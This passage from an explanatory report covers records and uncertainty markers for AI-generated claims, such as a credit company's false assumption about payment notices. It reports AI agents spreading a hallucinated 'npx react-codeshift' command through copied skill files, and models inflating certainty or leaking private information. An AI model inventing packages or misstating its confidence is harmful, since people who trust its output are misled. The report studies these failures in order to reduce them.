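Several older formats cover parts of the problem. A *software bill of materials* lists the packages in a product with their versions, suppliers and licences. The best-known formats for one are SPDX and CycloneDX. Both can record which packages depend on which, so a company that hears of a faulty package can find every product that contains it. The credit company needs the same kind of list for its claims, but an ordinary bill of materials would list the packages behind the credit function, not the claim about how often the provider sends a notice. CycloneDX comes closer than SPDX because, since version 1.6, it has had a section where a company can state a claim about a product with the reasoning, evidence and counter-evidence. The section was designed for compliance with security standards, but a team could probably adapt it.

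In-toto is a format for signed statements about the steps in making a piece of software, such as a statement that a particular test ran on a particular file. SLSA, a set of security levels for software supply chains, uses these statements to record which build system produced a program and from which source code. A valid signature shows who signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement can still be useless as evidence. For example, the credit company could sign a perfect record that its one-notice test had passed.

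Signatures can also break in ordinary work. Blake (2026) proposed an optional label for AI contributions to the kernel, with a signature over the exact state of the code. Contributors send kernel patches by email, and maintainers apply them to whatever version of the code is current. Blake conceded in April that this process would invalidate the signatures on most submissions, and withdrew the proposal.

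PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), can describe the history of almost anything. Its three basic elements are things, activities, and the people or systems responsible for them. In PROV, the assistant's answer is a thing that the conversation generated, the credit function derives from that answer, and the refund rules derive from the balances that the function produces. A program could follow those links from a false answer to everything built on it. However, PROV has no standard field for the result of a check, and somebody has to enter every link.

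*Content credentials*, a format from the industry coalition C2PA, add a signed history to a file, most often a photo or video. With text, the main difficulty is copying. If an employee pastes one paragraph of a document into an email, a credential stored in the document's metadata isn't copied with it. A credential encoded in invisible characters might be, but not if the employee retypes the paragraph.

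All of these formats can record a date. They differ in the rest of what a later reader needs:

| Format | Wording | Who or what stated it | Source | Check | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Trace and Git AI | In the linked conversation, if it survives | Yes, if an agent wrote the code | In the linked conversation, if it survives | No | No |
| Kernel label | No | Only that a model helped (at first, also which one) | No | No | No |
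| SPDX and CycloneDX | In CycloneDX's claims section | Supplier of each package | Evidence, in CycloneDX's claims section | As evidence, in the same section | Between packages |
| in-toto and SLSA | No | The signer | Source code of a program | Signed test results | No |
| W3C PROV | As added text | Yes | Yes | With added fields | Yes |
| C2PA | No | The signer and the tool | Earlier versions of the file | No | No |

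### The EU's marking rules

The law won't fill these gaps. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply.

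Whichever date applies to a particular assistant, the duty does little to help a team trace a claim. The article doesn't mention source code, and it's debatable whether code counts as text. It also puts the marking duty on the assistant's provider, so it doesn't require a developer to keep the mark when copying an answer into a configuration file.

The same article has a separate rule for organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. An internal refund policy falls outside that rule. Even when a text carries every required mark, readers learn only that a machine wrote it, as they did from Meta's labelled bot reply.

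### How records get lost

Git identifies each commit by a code that it computes partly from the commit's history, and a Git note is attached to that code. Developers often *rebase* their work, which recreates their commits on top of a newer version of the project. The new commits have new codes, and the notes stay with the old ones unless a tool copies them. Many teams also use *squash merges*, which combine all the commits in a piece of work into one. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) points out that this erases part of a project's authentic history, so a reader may no longer see which change came first or why.

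Git AI copies its notes after such operations, usually within a tenth of a second, and advertises that attribution is "never lost". The same page lists known gaps, including Git's own command for moving a file. In June 2026, Git AI's developers reported in a changelog that several teams had run into missing or wrong records after squash merges, rebases and contributions from separate copies of a project. They fixed the cases they found but gave no figures for how often records had gone missing.

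Reformatting causes a different error. If a program re-indents a whole file, blame lists the re-indenting commit as the last change to every affected line, so a reader following Agent Trace's lookup procedure searches for a trace of the wrong commit. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that SZZ, a common method for tracing bugs to their origin, is known to make this mistake.

A content hash still works after somebody moves the code, but not after somebody edits it, and people often edit AI-written code. *Agent or Human?* cites a study in which 45.1 percent of accepted contributions by Claude Code went through further changes. Other methods can tolerate some edits. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) compare fingerprints of many short, overlapping pieces of code, and can find a match even after some names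 have changed. They use this to look for the training data behind generated code, but a similar method might reconnect a record with edited code.

Measurements of loss are scarce, and most are indirect. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from code comments in which developers mentioned using AI, and looked for the first later change to each piece of code. It found that change for 12,996 pieces. The other 22,282, or 63 percent, didn't have enough history. That percentage is an upper limit on real loss, because some of the code may never have changed.

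Conversation logs are also incomplete. *Between the Commits* describes 205 projects with logged agent sessions. The median project had eight sessions, and 17.6 percent had only one. Someone who looks up a random line in such a project will usually find no logged conversation behind it.

When a person types in an assistant's advice by hand, nothing records where it came from, and nobody knows how often this happens. Even code that an assistant inserts directly can go unrecorded. *The Ground Is Shifting* gives the example of a function written with GitHub Copilot that looks identical to human work once the developer commits it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found AI-written commits in 6,699 projects, but it could count only those where a tool had left an explicit trace.

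### Cost, privacy and false reassurance

Records take time to write, and people who see no use for them will skip them, as the kernel's contributors did. But the cost is easy to justify for a load-bearing claim. If the credit company's developer takes two minutes to write a record, it costs €3, while looking up the provider's documentation again costs €15. The record is worth writing if it has at least a 20 percent chance of saving somebody from repeating the check. This calculation doesn't justify recording everything, so the team should record only load-bearing claims about the outside world.

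Linuxiac reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, thinks the tools don't matter as long as developers understand what they are doing. So the kernel's rules make a person responsible for every submission. This works well while that person is available and remembers, but it doesn't help the accounts team at the credit company, which needs to know what the developer believed about the provider and why, possibly after the developer has left.

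Privacy is a stronger objection. A conversation with an assistant can contain customer data, passwords or remarks about colleagues, and a link to it from the code may expose them to everyone on the project. If the company restricts access or deletes old conversations, the link stops being useful. It is better to copy the question and the one sentence that matters into the record, and treat the link as an extra.

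The most serious worry is that people will mistake a neat record for proof, or will read it and carry on as before. The closest experiment supports the second worry more than the first. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) had 26 researchers edit AI-written text about scientific papers, once with ordinary citations and once with an interface that matched each claim to evidence in the papers and flagged unsupported ones. The researchers trusted the model less with the detailed interface, but they didn't rely on its text measurably less. They had limited time, and some found the interface cluttered. The study also measured reliance crudely, by how much of the text people changed, and someone who checks a sentence and finds it correct has no reason to change it.

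Still, a warning that people can ignore probably isn't enough. A record is more likely to change what people do if a requirement depends on it. For example, the credit company could forbid any rule that pays out money from depending on a claim whose record has no successful check. The record also has to show plainly when nobody has checked the claim, since a blank field could mean that somebody forgot to fill it in.

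### A record for the payment notice

The following record is an example, not a standard. The credit company's developer could have written most of it on the day of the conversation. The assistant's name is fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | PAY-1 |
| What the code relies on | The provider sends each payment notice exactly once |
| The assistant's words | "Yes, the provider normally sends one notice for each completed payment." |
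| Stated by | ExampleChat 3, without web search, to the developer of the credit function |
| Source | None given |
| Date | 12 January 2026 |
| Check | Not checked. The automated test sends only one notice, so it is not evidence |
| What depends on it | The credit function, which has no duplicate check. Added 20 April 2026: the rules for closed accounts and small balances |
| Check again | Before anything new depends on it, and when the provider changes its service |

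Writing the second and third entries one above the other might have exposed the mismatch. The record also works for code the developer typed by hand, since it doesn't depend on who wrote the lines.

A plain text file in the same project as the code is a good place for the record. Unlike a Git note, the file survives rebases and squash merges. The record's number, PAY-1, should go in a comment at the top of the credit function, where a duplicate check would be. It also has to appear in the description of the balance data, because the accounts team never opens the function. Without that second reference, nobody would have made the April entry.

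On 20 April, the accounts team would then have seen that the balances it was about to pay out relied on an unchecked claim, and could have asked for the €15 check first. Once the developer has read the provider's documentation, the check entry should change to "False", with the page, the date and the developer's name. The record should stay in the file after the repair, so that a colleague who later wonders why the duplicate check exists can look up PAY-1 before deleting that check.

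## Stating how certain a claim is and keeping that statement attached

The record PAY-1 shows that nobody has checked whether the payment provider repeats its notices. It doesn't give the probability that the claim is false, and most people who rely on the balances will never open it. A useful uncertainty marker is short enough to be copied along with the claim and clear enough that the next reader knows what to do.

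### Four things a marker can cover

People call a claim "uncertain" for at least four reasons, and a marker can cover any of them.

| What the marker covers | Example for the payment notice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | "The assistant is 90 percent sure" | A different model, or another run of the same one |
| The strength of the source | "No source given" | Somebody finds the provider's documentation |
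| Whether anyone has checked | "Not checked" | A lookup or a test |
| How long the claim stays valid | "Check again when the provider changes its service" | Time, or a new version of the service |

A claim can do well on one of these and badly on another. An assistant may be very confident about a claim it has no source for. A developer may have checked a claim carefully two years ago against documentation that has since changed. If the marker is a single word or number, readers have to guess what it refers to, as with the undefined "confidence" in Agent Trace's example.

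Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, raise the same problem for agents that pass work to each other. A single score can show the next agent that a result is risky but not why, so the agent can't tell whether to ask the user, try again or look for better evidence. They call it "confidence laundering" when even that warning is missing. For example, one agent chooses between two nearly equal options, and the next receives a database query that looks as reliable as any other. They want agents to pass on part of their internal state with each result, which another model may be able to use but a person reading a configuration file can't.

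### What calibration means

An assistant is *calibrated* if the claims it states with 90 percent confidence turn out to be true 90 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other confidence level.

Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions. It gives 90 percent confidence for 100 of the answers, and 70 of those are right. It gives 60 percent confidence for the other 100, and 55 of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points. Their average, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the *expected calibration error*, which is 12.5 points here.

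A low calibration error doesn't make an assistant's confidence figures useful. An assistant that is right three-quarters of the time and attaches "75 percent" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Calibration also depends on the questions, so the same assistant could be well calibrated on programming languages and far too confident about payment providers.

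A calibrated number could replace the guess for p in the rule for deciding whether a check is worthwhile. For the most dangerous claims, it would change little. Checking whether the provider repeats its notices pays off if the chance of an error is above 0.3 percent, so even a calibrated "99 percent sure" wouldn't justify skipping a €15 check. The number matters more when checking is expensive. Getting the lawyer's opinion on refunding small balances pays off only if the chance of an error is above 8.3 percent, so the company could skip it at a calibrated 95 percent and should pay for it at 80 percent.

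### Do hedging words track accuracy?

Assistants rarely give percentages unless asked. Instead they use *hedges*, words such as "probably" or "I think" that weaken a statement. A hedge could be useful even if a model doesn't use it the way people do. If the claims a model called "fairly certain" were consistently correct 70 percent of the time, a team could learn that and act on it.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether a model's hedges predict its accuracy, using seven models and seven question sets, including maths, medicine and law. For each hedge, they calculated how often the answers containing it were right, then used that share to predict accuracy on new questions. The calibration error averaged 8.2 points when the new questions came from the same set and 17.7 points when they came from a different one. The latter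 was slightly worse than the 16.6-point error for the percentages the models gave when asked how confident they were. Much of the shift in a hedge's accuracy followed the difficulty of the subject, with the same hedge accompanying more right answers on an easy set than on a hard one.

The order of the hedges also changed from set to set. If "likely" ranks above "possibly" in medicine, it should in law too, but the correlation between the rankings in different sets averaged only 0.21, where 1 means the same order every time. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, was more consistent than most, with errors of 8.6 points within a set and 11.8 across sets.

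Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They compared each model's hedges with its consistency, meaning how rarely its other answers to the same question contradicted the hedged sentence. For GPT-5, the average gap between the consistency that usually accompanied a hedge and the actual consistency rose from 0.11 within a set to 0.26 across sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12.

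These models seemed to rank their hedges much more consistently than the older ones, largely because the researchers counted sentences without any hedge as a category of their own. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So whether a model hedged probably matters more than which hedge it chose. A developer can treat any hedge as a reason to check, but shouldn't assume that "likely" is safer than "probably".

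The absence of a hedge is weak evidence that a claim is true. Liu and Cohan told their models to hedge when unsure, but a model can be consistent and still wrong. Without such an instruction, hedges can be rare. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time and hedged in only 7.5 percent of its responses.

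Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage doesn't reliably help. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence for 23 variants of open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the share of ten runs that gave the same answer, then hedges, and finally stated percentages. The models favoured multiples of five and sometimes gave less than 25 percent on questions with four options, even though a random guess would be right 25 percent of the time. But these were small and medium-sized models, and in the study by Liu, Zong and colleagues, GPT-4o's percentages had an error of only 7.6 points.

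### How readers understand hedges

Even if a model used its hedges consistently, different readers would interpret them differently. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17 to an 89 percent chance, with an average of 42 percent. People also take "possible" to mean a higher chance when the outcome is worse, for example deafness rather than insomnia. The word may therefore suggest a higher chance in a note about refunds than in a note about a misaligned button.

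Terranova and colleagues had 64 people read hedged answers in their own language and give a lower and an upper limit for how confident the AI seemed. For English phrases, the average range was 23 points wide. Italian and Hindi readers gave higher figures for the weakest phrases than most others did, and Japanese readers gave lower figures for the strongest. A model had written the phrases separately in each language, so some of these differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers. Still, a company that translates its procedures can't assume a hedge will be equally strong in the new language.

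A hedge next to an answer can change what people do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. People who see the claim later, in a balance or a policy, don't see the hedge.

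### Highlighting doubtful code

Code editors can mark doubt by shading parts of a program. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of choosing what to shade. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three short programs that OpenAI's Codex model had written, all of which contained errors. One program had no shading, one had shading on the words and symbols to which the model had assigned the lowest probabilities, and one had shading on those that a programmer would probably need to change.

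| Shading | Average time (limit 10 minutes) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Least probable for the model | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Most likely to need a change | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Shading the code that the model gave a low probability didn't help. When a model names a function, there are many good options, so each has a low probability even though none is wrong. People worked faster when the shading marked code they were likely to change than when it marked improbable code, but the differences in tests passed could have been chance. People also changed more of the code when it was shaded, leaving about 35 percent of it as it was, compared with 54 percent of the same code without shading.

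The successful method had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose what to shade by watching nine other programmers correct the same programs. A real tool would have to predict which parts of the code will need changing before anyone has corrected it. Current models might do this fairly well for ordinary bugs. To flag the credit function's missing check, a tool would have to shade where the provider's messages enter the program.

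The programmers found exact probabilities distracting and preferred shading. They also wanted to know why the tool had marked something. A short reason, such as "assumes no duplicate notices", would probably help a reviewer more than "83 percent".

### What programmers write down unprompted

Some programmers record their doubts without any tool. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript projects on GitHub for code comments from November 2022 to July 2025 that mentioned AI help. After removing duplicates, they had 6,540 comments, of which 96 contained one of four words that programmers use to mark unfinished work, such as TODO or FIXME. They read these 96 and discarded 15 as irrelevant, which left 81 in which programmers mentioned AI and also admitted that work was unfinished or doubtful.

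In 34 of the 81 cases, the developer expressed doubt about AI-generated work and left it for later. One wrote that Copilot had suggested a function and added, "I have no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for searching text). In 22 others, the developer blamed the AI for an existing problem, and in 19 the AI was helping to fix one. The remaining six showed no clear link between the AI and the problem.

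The ratio of 34 to 6,540, about half a percent, does not measure the share of AI-generated code that programmers doubt. The 6,540 are comments that mention AI, and most code that AI helped to write probably has no such comment. The 34 include only doubts that somebody wrote down in a comment that named an AI tool and contained one of the four words. The count would miss "ChatGPT wrote this, may be wrong", which contains none of those words. It would also miss "TODO: can this arrive twice?" from a developer who had asked an assistant and typed the code by hand, because that comment doesn't name a tool.

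Estimating how often developers have doubts they don't write down would require a different method, such as asking them about a random sample of their AI-assisted code soon after they write it. The comments do show that some programmers notice their doubts and keep the code anyway. The comments are easy to search for, so a team can find its own in a few minutes.

### How hedges get lost

A hedge may be lost when the text is rewritten. For *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase single sentences. The models changed the stated certainty of 38 to 64 percent of the scientific findings and 24 to 38 percent of the sentences from X-ray reports. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and the paraphrase presented it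 as the cause.

Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 percent of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. These percentages are approximate, because another model judged which version was more certain and the people who checked a sample often disagreed with each other. Human writers also make claims sound more certain. Belem and colleagues cite research in which about 30 percent of scientific findings were stated with more certainty in the media.

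Summaries can also lose the statement of how certain a claim is. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise 1,200 clinical documents for other clinicians and rewrite them for patients. The new text kept the original level of certainty for only 34 to 46 percent of the conditions it still mentioned. Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements raised this to between 43 and 63 percent. These figures are only a rough guide to the loss of hedges, because about a third of the expressions ruled a condition out ("no evidence of") instead of hedging, and reviewers found errors in 18 percent of a sample of the reference data. Informal hedges may be especially likely to disappear. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese videos lost conversational hedges and gained a smaller number of formal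 ones.

Agents often hand work to each other in summaries. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents 36 short scenarios in which one agent had to pass facts to another, along with restrictions and hedges such as "not confirmed". It scores each item from 0 (missing) to 1 (fully preserved).

| What the summary had to preserve | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, in summaries of various formats | 0.94 | 0.84 |
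| Hedges, with a limit of 25 words | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Facts needed for the task, with a limit of 25 words | 1.00 | 0.97 |

There were only 14 hedges, so their scores are approximate, but the gap is large. The 25-word limit is also very tight. These models kept most hedges when they had more room, so a team can prevent much of the loss by letting agents write more. Turning an answer into code removes more of the hedging than any summary does, as happened when the credit function lost the word "normally".

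### Wording that the next agent will follow

A marker can stay attached to a claim and still have little effect. Wang and colleagues gave an agent private information, such as the reason for somebody's absence, with different warnings or with none. They then asked it to write something for people who weren't supposed to know. Without a warning, GPT-5-mini disclosed the information in 44 of 48 cases. "Use discretion" lowered this only to 35. Asking the agent to consider not disclosing the information lowered the number to 6, and stating that the information was confidential lowered it to 2.

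The experiment was about privacy, but the lesson probably applies to doubtful claims too. Like "use discretion", the note "Probably sends one notice" leaves the next agent to work out what to do, whereas "Not checked: do not pay out money on this basis" includes the instruction.

A labelled field in a fixed format worked even better than a sentence. When each fact came with a list of the people allowed to see it, GPT-5-mini disclosed nothing in 48 cases, but when the researchers reversed the lists, it disclosed the information in 44. A team that adds a "checked" field should therefore control who can set it to "yes", because an agent will probably follow a wrong entry as readily as a right one.

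*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes systems in which agents attach confidence values to their answers so that other agents can give less weight to doubtful answers. If the values are poorly calibrated, this weighting will be unreliable. A field that records whether anyone has checked the claim avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

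### Carrying doubt through a calculation

A number loses its stated uncertainty even faster than a sentence does. If a developer types a guess of 20 percent into a formula, everything calculated from it looks exact. *A First-Order Type for Uncertain Data* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2014) proposed a data type called Uncertain to prevent this. Its main example is a phone that calculates walking speed from GPS positions. Small errors in the positions can produce absurd speeds, such as 59 miles an hour, which an ordinary program treats as fact.

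A variable of this type holds a method for drawing random values from a range of possibilities, not a single number. Adding two such variables produces another, which draws a value from each and adds them. To decide something, such as whether somebody is walking fast, the program draws as many values as it needs to judge how likely that is. The developer can require stronger evidence for more important decisions.

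The type also records which inputs each result came from, which matters when two numbers depend on the same claim. Suppose the credit company puts the chance that its provider repeats notices at 20 percent. If the provider does repeat them, the refund rules for closed accounts and for small balances will each pay out €3,600 of false credit. The company has set aside €5,000 for such losses.

| Total loss | If the program treats the two losses as independent | If both depend on the same claim |
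|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 80% |
| €3,600 | 32% | 0% |
| €7,200 | 4% | 20% |

Both losses depend on whether the provider repeats its notices, so they happen together, and the chance of losing more than the company has set aside is 20 percent. Treating the losses as independent gives the same expected loss, €1,440, but puts that chance at 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, which is a fifth of the true figure.

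The correct approach is for the developer to define the doubt once and use the same variable in both calculations, so that each time the program draws a value for it, that value applies to both losses. The type can't help if two departments each enter "20 percent" in their own spreadsheets, because nothing connects the two cells. If both entries are labeled PAY-1, a reader can see that they refer to the same doubt. The type only preserves the 20 percent, which is still a guess.

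### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec say a model should express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, especially if the stakes are high. They rank the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence.

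The Model Spec says the model should generally attempt the task and state its assumptions, but ask first when the request is too unclear. The constitution says Claude should avoid assuming too much about what a user really wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For long tasks where waiting for a person would cause long delays, it suggests that Claude find a way to ask while continuing to work, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse.

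In practice, the two approaches probably differ less than this suggests, since both allow for asking and for proceeding. Both are also goals that agents may not meet, and in the *SWE-chat* sessions agents rarely signalled uncertainty. Even a model that fully met them could state its assumption only in the chat. A team that wants a more lasting record can add a rule to its agents' instruction file, for example that any assumption about an outside service must go into the project's file of claims.

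### When everything has a marker

If a team marks every claim, readers will soon start to ignore the markers. When a system depends on 200 claims and 4 percent of them are false, a reader who follows up every marker has to check an average of 25 claims to find one error, and few people will keep that up. Models make this worse by adding hedges of their own. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) classed some hesitation as performed rather than genuine, and found it about twice as dense in model-written texts as in texts written by people.

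The experiments support this objection for general markers. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice, shading improbable code didn't help programmers, and the words "use discretion" barely restrained an agent. Markers that pointed to a particular problem or action worked better. A team could therefore mark only the claims about the outside world that its design depends on and that nobody has checked. If a fifth of those are false, a reader will find about one error in every five checks, which is often enough to keep them checking.

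Marking only some claims carries a risk too, because people may assume the unmarked ones are safe. In one of Vasconcelos and colleagues' tasks, correcting only the shaded code was enough to pass the tests but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine people who saw that shading made this mistake. The mistake was about as common in the other groups, but people with the shading submitted the faulty program sooner. These numbers are too small to settle the matter. A team can still reduce the risk by stating in its file of claims that nobody has assessed the unmarked ones.

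At the credit company, the comment above the function could read "PAY-1, not checked. The same notice may arrive twice. Don't pay out these balances until somebody has read the provider's documentation." For the accounts team, the balance column could be headed "Balance (not cleared for payout, see PAY-1)". If the export program adds this heading automatically, every new spreadsheet made from the data will include it.

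## How a wrong claim spreads and how errors add up

The warning above the balance column appears only in spreadsheets exported after the company adds it. By then, the false claim may have multiplied in three ways, each of which needs a different kind of search. A colleague may have copied the credit function into another product. Developers at other companies may have asked an assistant about repeated notices and got the same wrong answer. The company has also kept adding rules and reports that depend on the old error.

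| Process | What multiplies | How to find the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One text, passed from file to file | Search for the text |
| Independent repetition | An answer that many people get separately | Ask the same question again, or look for the same failure in many places |
| Accumulation | Old errors, and the work that depends on them | Recheck old claims |

### Copying: react-codeshift

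On 17 October 2025, wshobson/agents, a public collection of instructions for coding agents, received 47 skill files written by a language model. At least two of them included commands beginning "npx react-codeshift" for agents to run when updating old code for React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. The program npx runs a JavaScript package and offers to download it if it isn't on the computer. Nobody had ever published a package called react-codeshift. The model had probably combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

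Eriksen searched GitHub for commands that call unpublished packages and traced the name to that commit (*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*). The name appeared in more than 200 projects in December and in 237 by 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered it so that no attacker could.

That number greatly overstates how many people decided to rely on the command. Almost all the projects are direct forks, full copies that a GitHub user can make with one click. One person had put the skill into more than 30 projects. Most of the projects' owners probably never read the line. But a few people edited the text. One translated the file into Japanese, another replaced npx with a similar program, bunx, and both kept the invented name.

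Eriksen tracked downloads of the empty package to find out whether anything ran the command. There were about 74 on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to mirrors and security scanners, which download new packages automatically, and the other 12 to agents following the skill.

Some agents may well have run the command, but the download counts are weak evidence that they did. According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, an old explanation of the registry's statistics, the counts include downloads by build servers, mirrors and robots, and don't measure users. Two or three downloads a day is a little more than usual, since npm's *download counts* puts 87 percent of packages at no more than one a day. Eriksen also reports that downloads of similar unpublished names normally drop to zero after the first day. But a name that appears in 237 public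 projects may attract robots that an obscure name doesn't, and Eriksen's own search was automated.

The episode did no known harm. The package is an empty placeholder, and Eriksen found no major projects among the copies. Aikido, which published the article, sells tools against this kind of attack, so it benefits if readers see skill files as a new danger. But the commit and the copies are public, so outsiders can check the main facts.

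Somebody seems to have corrected the original file by 7 March, because Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), a security audit from that day, describes the skill as running the real jscodeshift. The correction didn't reach every copy. The invented command was still in skills.sh's *react modernization*, a page in a public directory of skills, in May, and in skills.cat's *react modernization*, a page in another directory, in July. On both pages, it is just below the line that installs the real jscodeshift.

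A registry lookup no longer exposes the error, because the name is now registered. The skill also relies on the claim that the package can update React code, which is still false. A team can still search the text of all its projects for "react-codeshift" within seconds.

### Many people, one false answer

A false claim can also spread without anyone copying it. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, gives an example from Soundslice, a service that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play and edit. In the error logs, Holovaty noticed uploaded screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary typed characters. Soundslice had never supported this format. After puzzling over the uploads for weeks, Holovaty tried ChatGPT and found that it was telling people to create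 a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it.

The company considered putting disclaimers on its site. Instead, it built an importer for tablature, which had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list of things to write that year. It also changed its text to mention the feature. Holovaty was happy to help users but uneasy about developing features "in response to misinformation".

The account doesn't include the number of uploads, so it's unclear how common the false answer was. It came to light because all the disappointed users ended up at the same company, and their screenshots revealed where they had got the idea. The false belief about payment notices is much harder to spot from outside. Each company's duplicates end up in its own accounts, where they look like its own bookkeeping error, and the provider sees only that it delivered its notices.

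Soundslice could also make the claim true, which is rarely possible. A tax office, for example, won't change a rate because an assistant misstated it. And Soundslice had to solve the problem even though it had never asked the assistant anything.

### A thousand firms

When many people ask similar questions, the errors in the answers they get may be related. Churilov, for example, got the same 104 invented package names from all five models. Related errors don't change the average number of errors, but they make the number vary much more, as with related claims in one system.

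Suppose each of 1,000 firms acts on an assistant's answer and has a 4 percent chance of failing because the answer is false. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.04, or 40, whether or not the failures are related.

To measure the variation, count each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The variance for one firm is p(1 − p), or 0.0384. The variance of the total is the sum of the firms' variances plus the covariances between firms. Counting each pair in both directions, there are N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between two firms' failures. The variance of the total is therefore:

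Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far the total typically is from 40. If the failures are independent, ρ is 0, so the variance is 38.4 and the standard deviation is about 6. If ρ is 0.68, the variance is 38.4 × 680.32, or about 26,100, and the standard deviation is about 162.

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
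|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 44 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 124 |
| 0.68 | 40 | 162 |

If failures are independent, the total will be between 28 and 52 about 95 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.68, it will usually be well below 40 and occasionally far above it. For example, a 65 percent chance of no failures, a 32 percent chance of about 40 and a 3 percent chance of all 1,000 would give roughly this correlation. Begin and colleagues saw a milder version in their simulated prediction markets, where the agents were all right or all wrong much more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

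The correlation of 0.68 is only illustrative. It comes from the same study of small models, which were wrong far more than 4 percent of the time. Real firms word their questions differently, use different assistants and sometimes read the documentation, so the correlation between their errors is probably lower. But even a correlation of 0.05 makes the standard deviation seven times as large as it would be with independent errors.

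For a single firm, the chance of failure is 4 percent in every row of the table. A check is therefore worth the same as before, unless a failure does more harm when many other firms fail too, for instance if they all need the provider's support staff in the same week. The correlation matters more to organisations that deal with all the firms, such as an insurer. An insurer with enough money to cover 60 failures would almost certainly be safe if the errors were independent, but not if all 1,000 firms could fail together. One advantage of shared errors is that a single prominent warning from the provider could correct them everywhere.

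### When agents share false information

Firms that use different models can still make the same mistakes if the models read the same misleading page. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model decide which side has won a bet. The models' errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Combining the models raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, compared with about 9 if their errors had been independent.

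*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) examines how shared information affects a whole market. It starts from the same arithmetic as the example of the 1,000 firms. Part of the variance of the agents' average error shrinks as more agents join, but the rest, which equals the correlation between agents' errors times the variance of one agent's error, does not.

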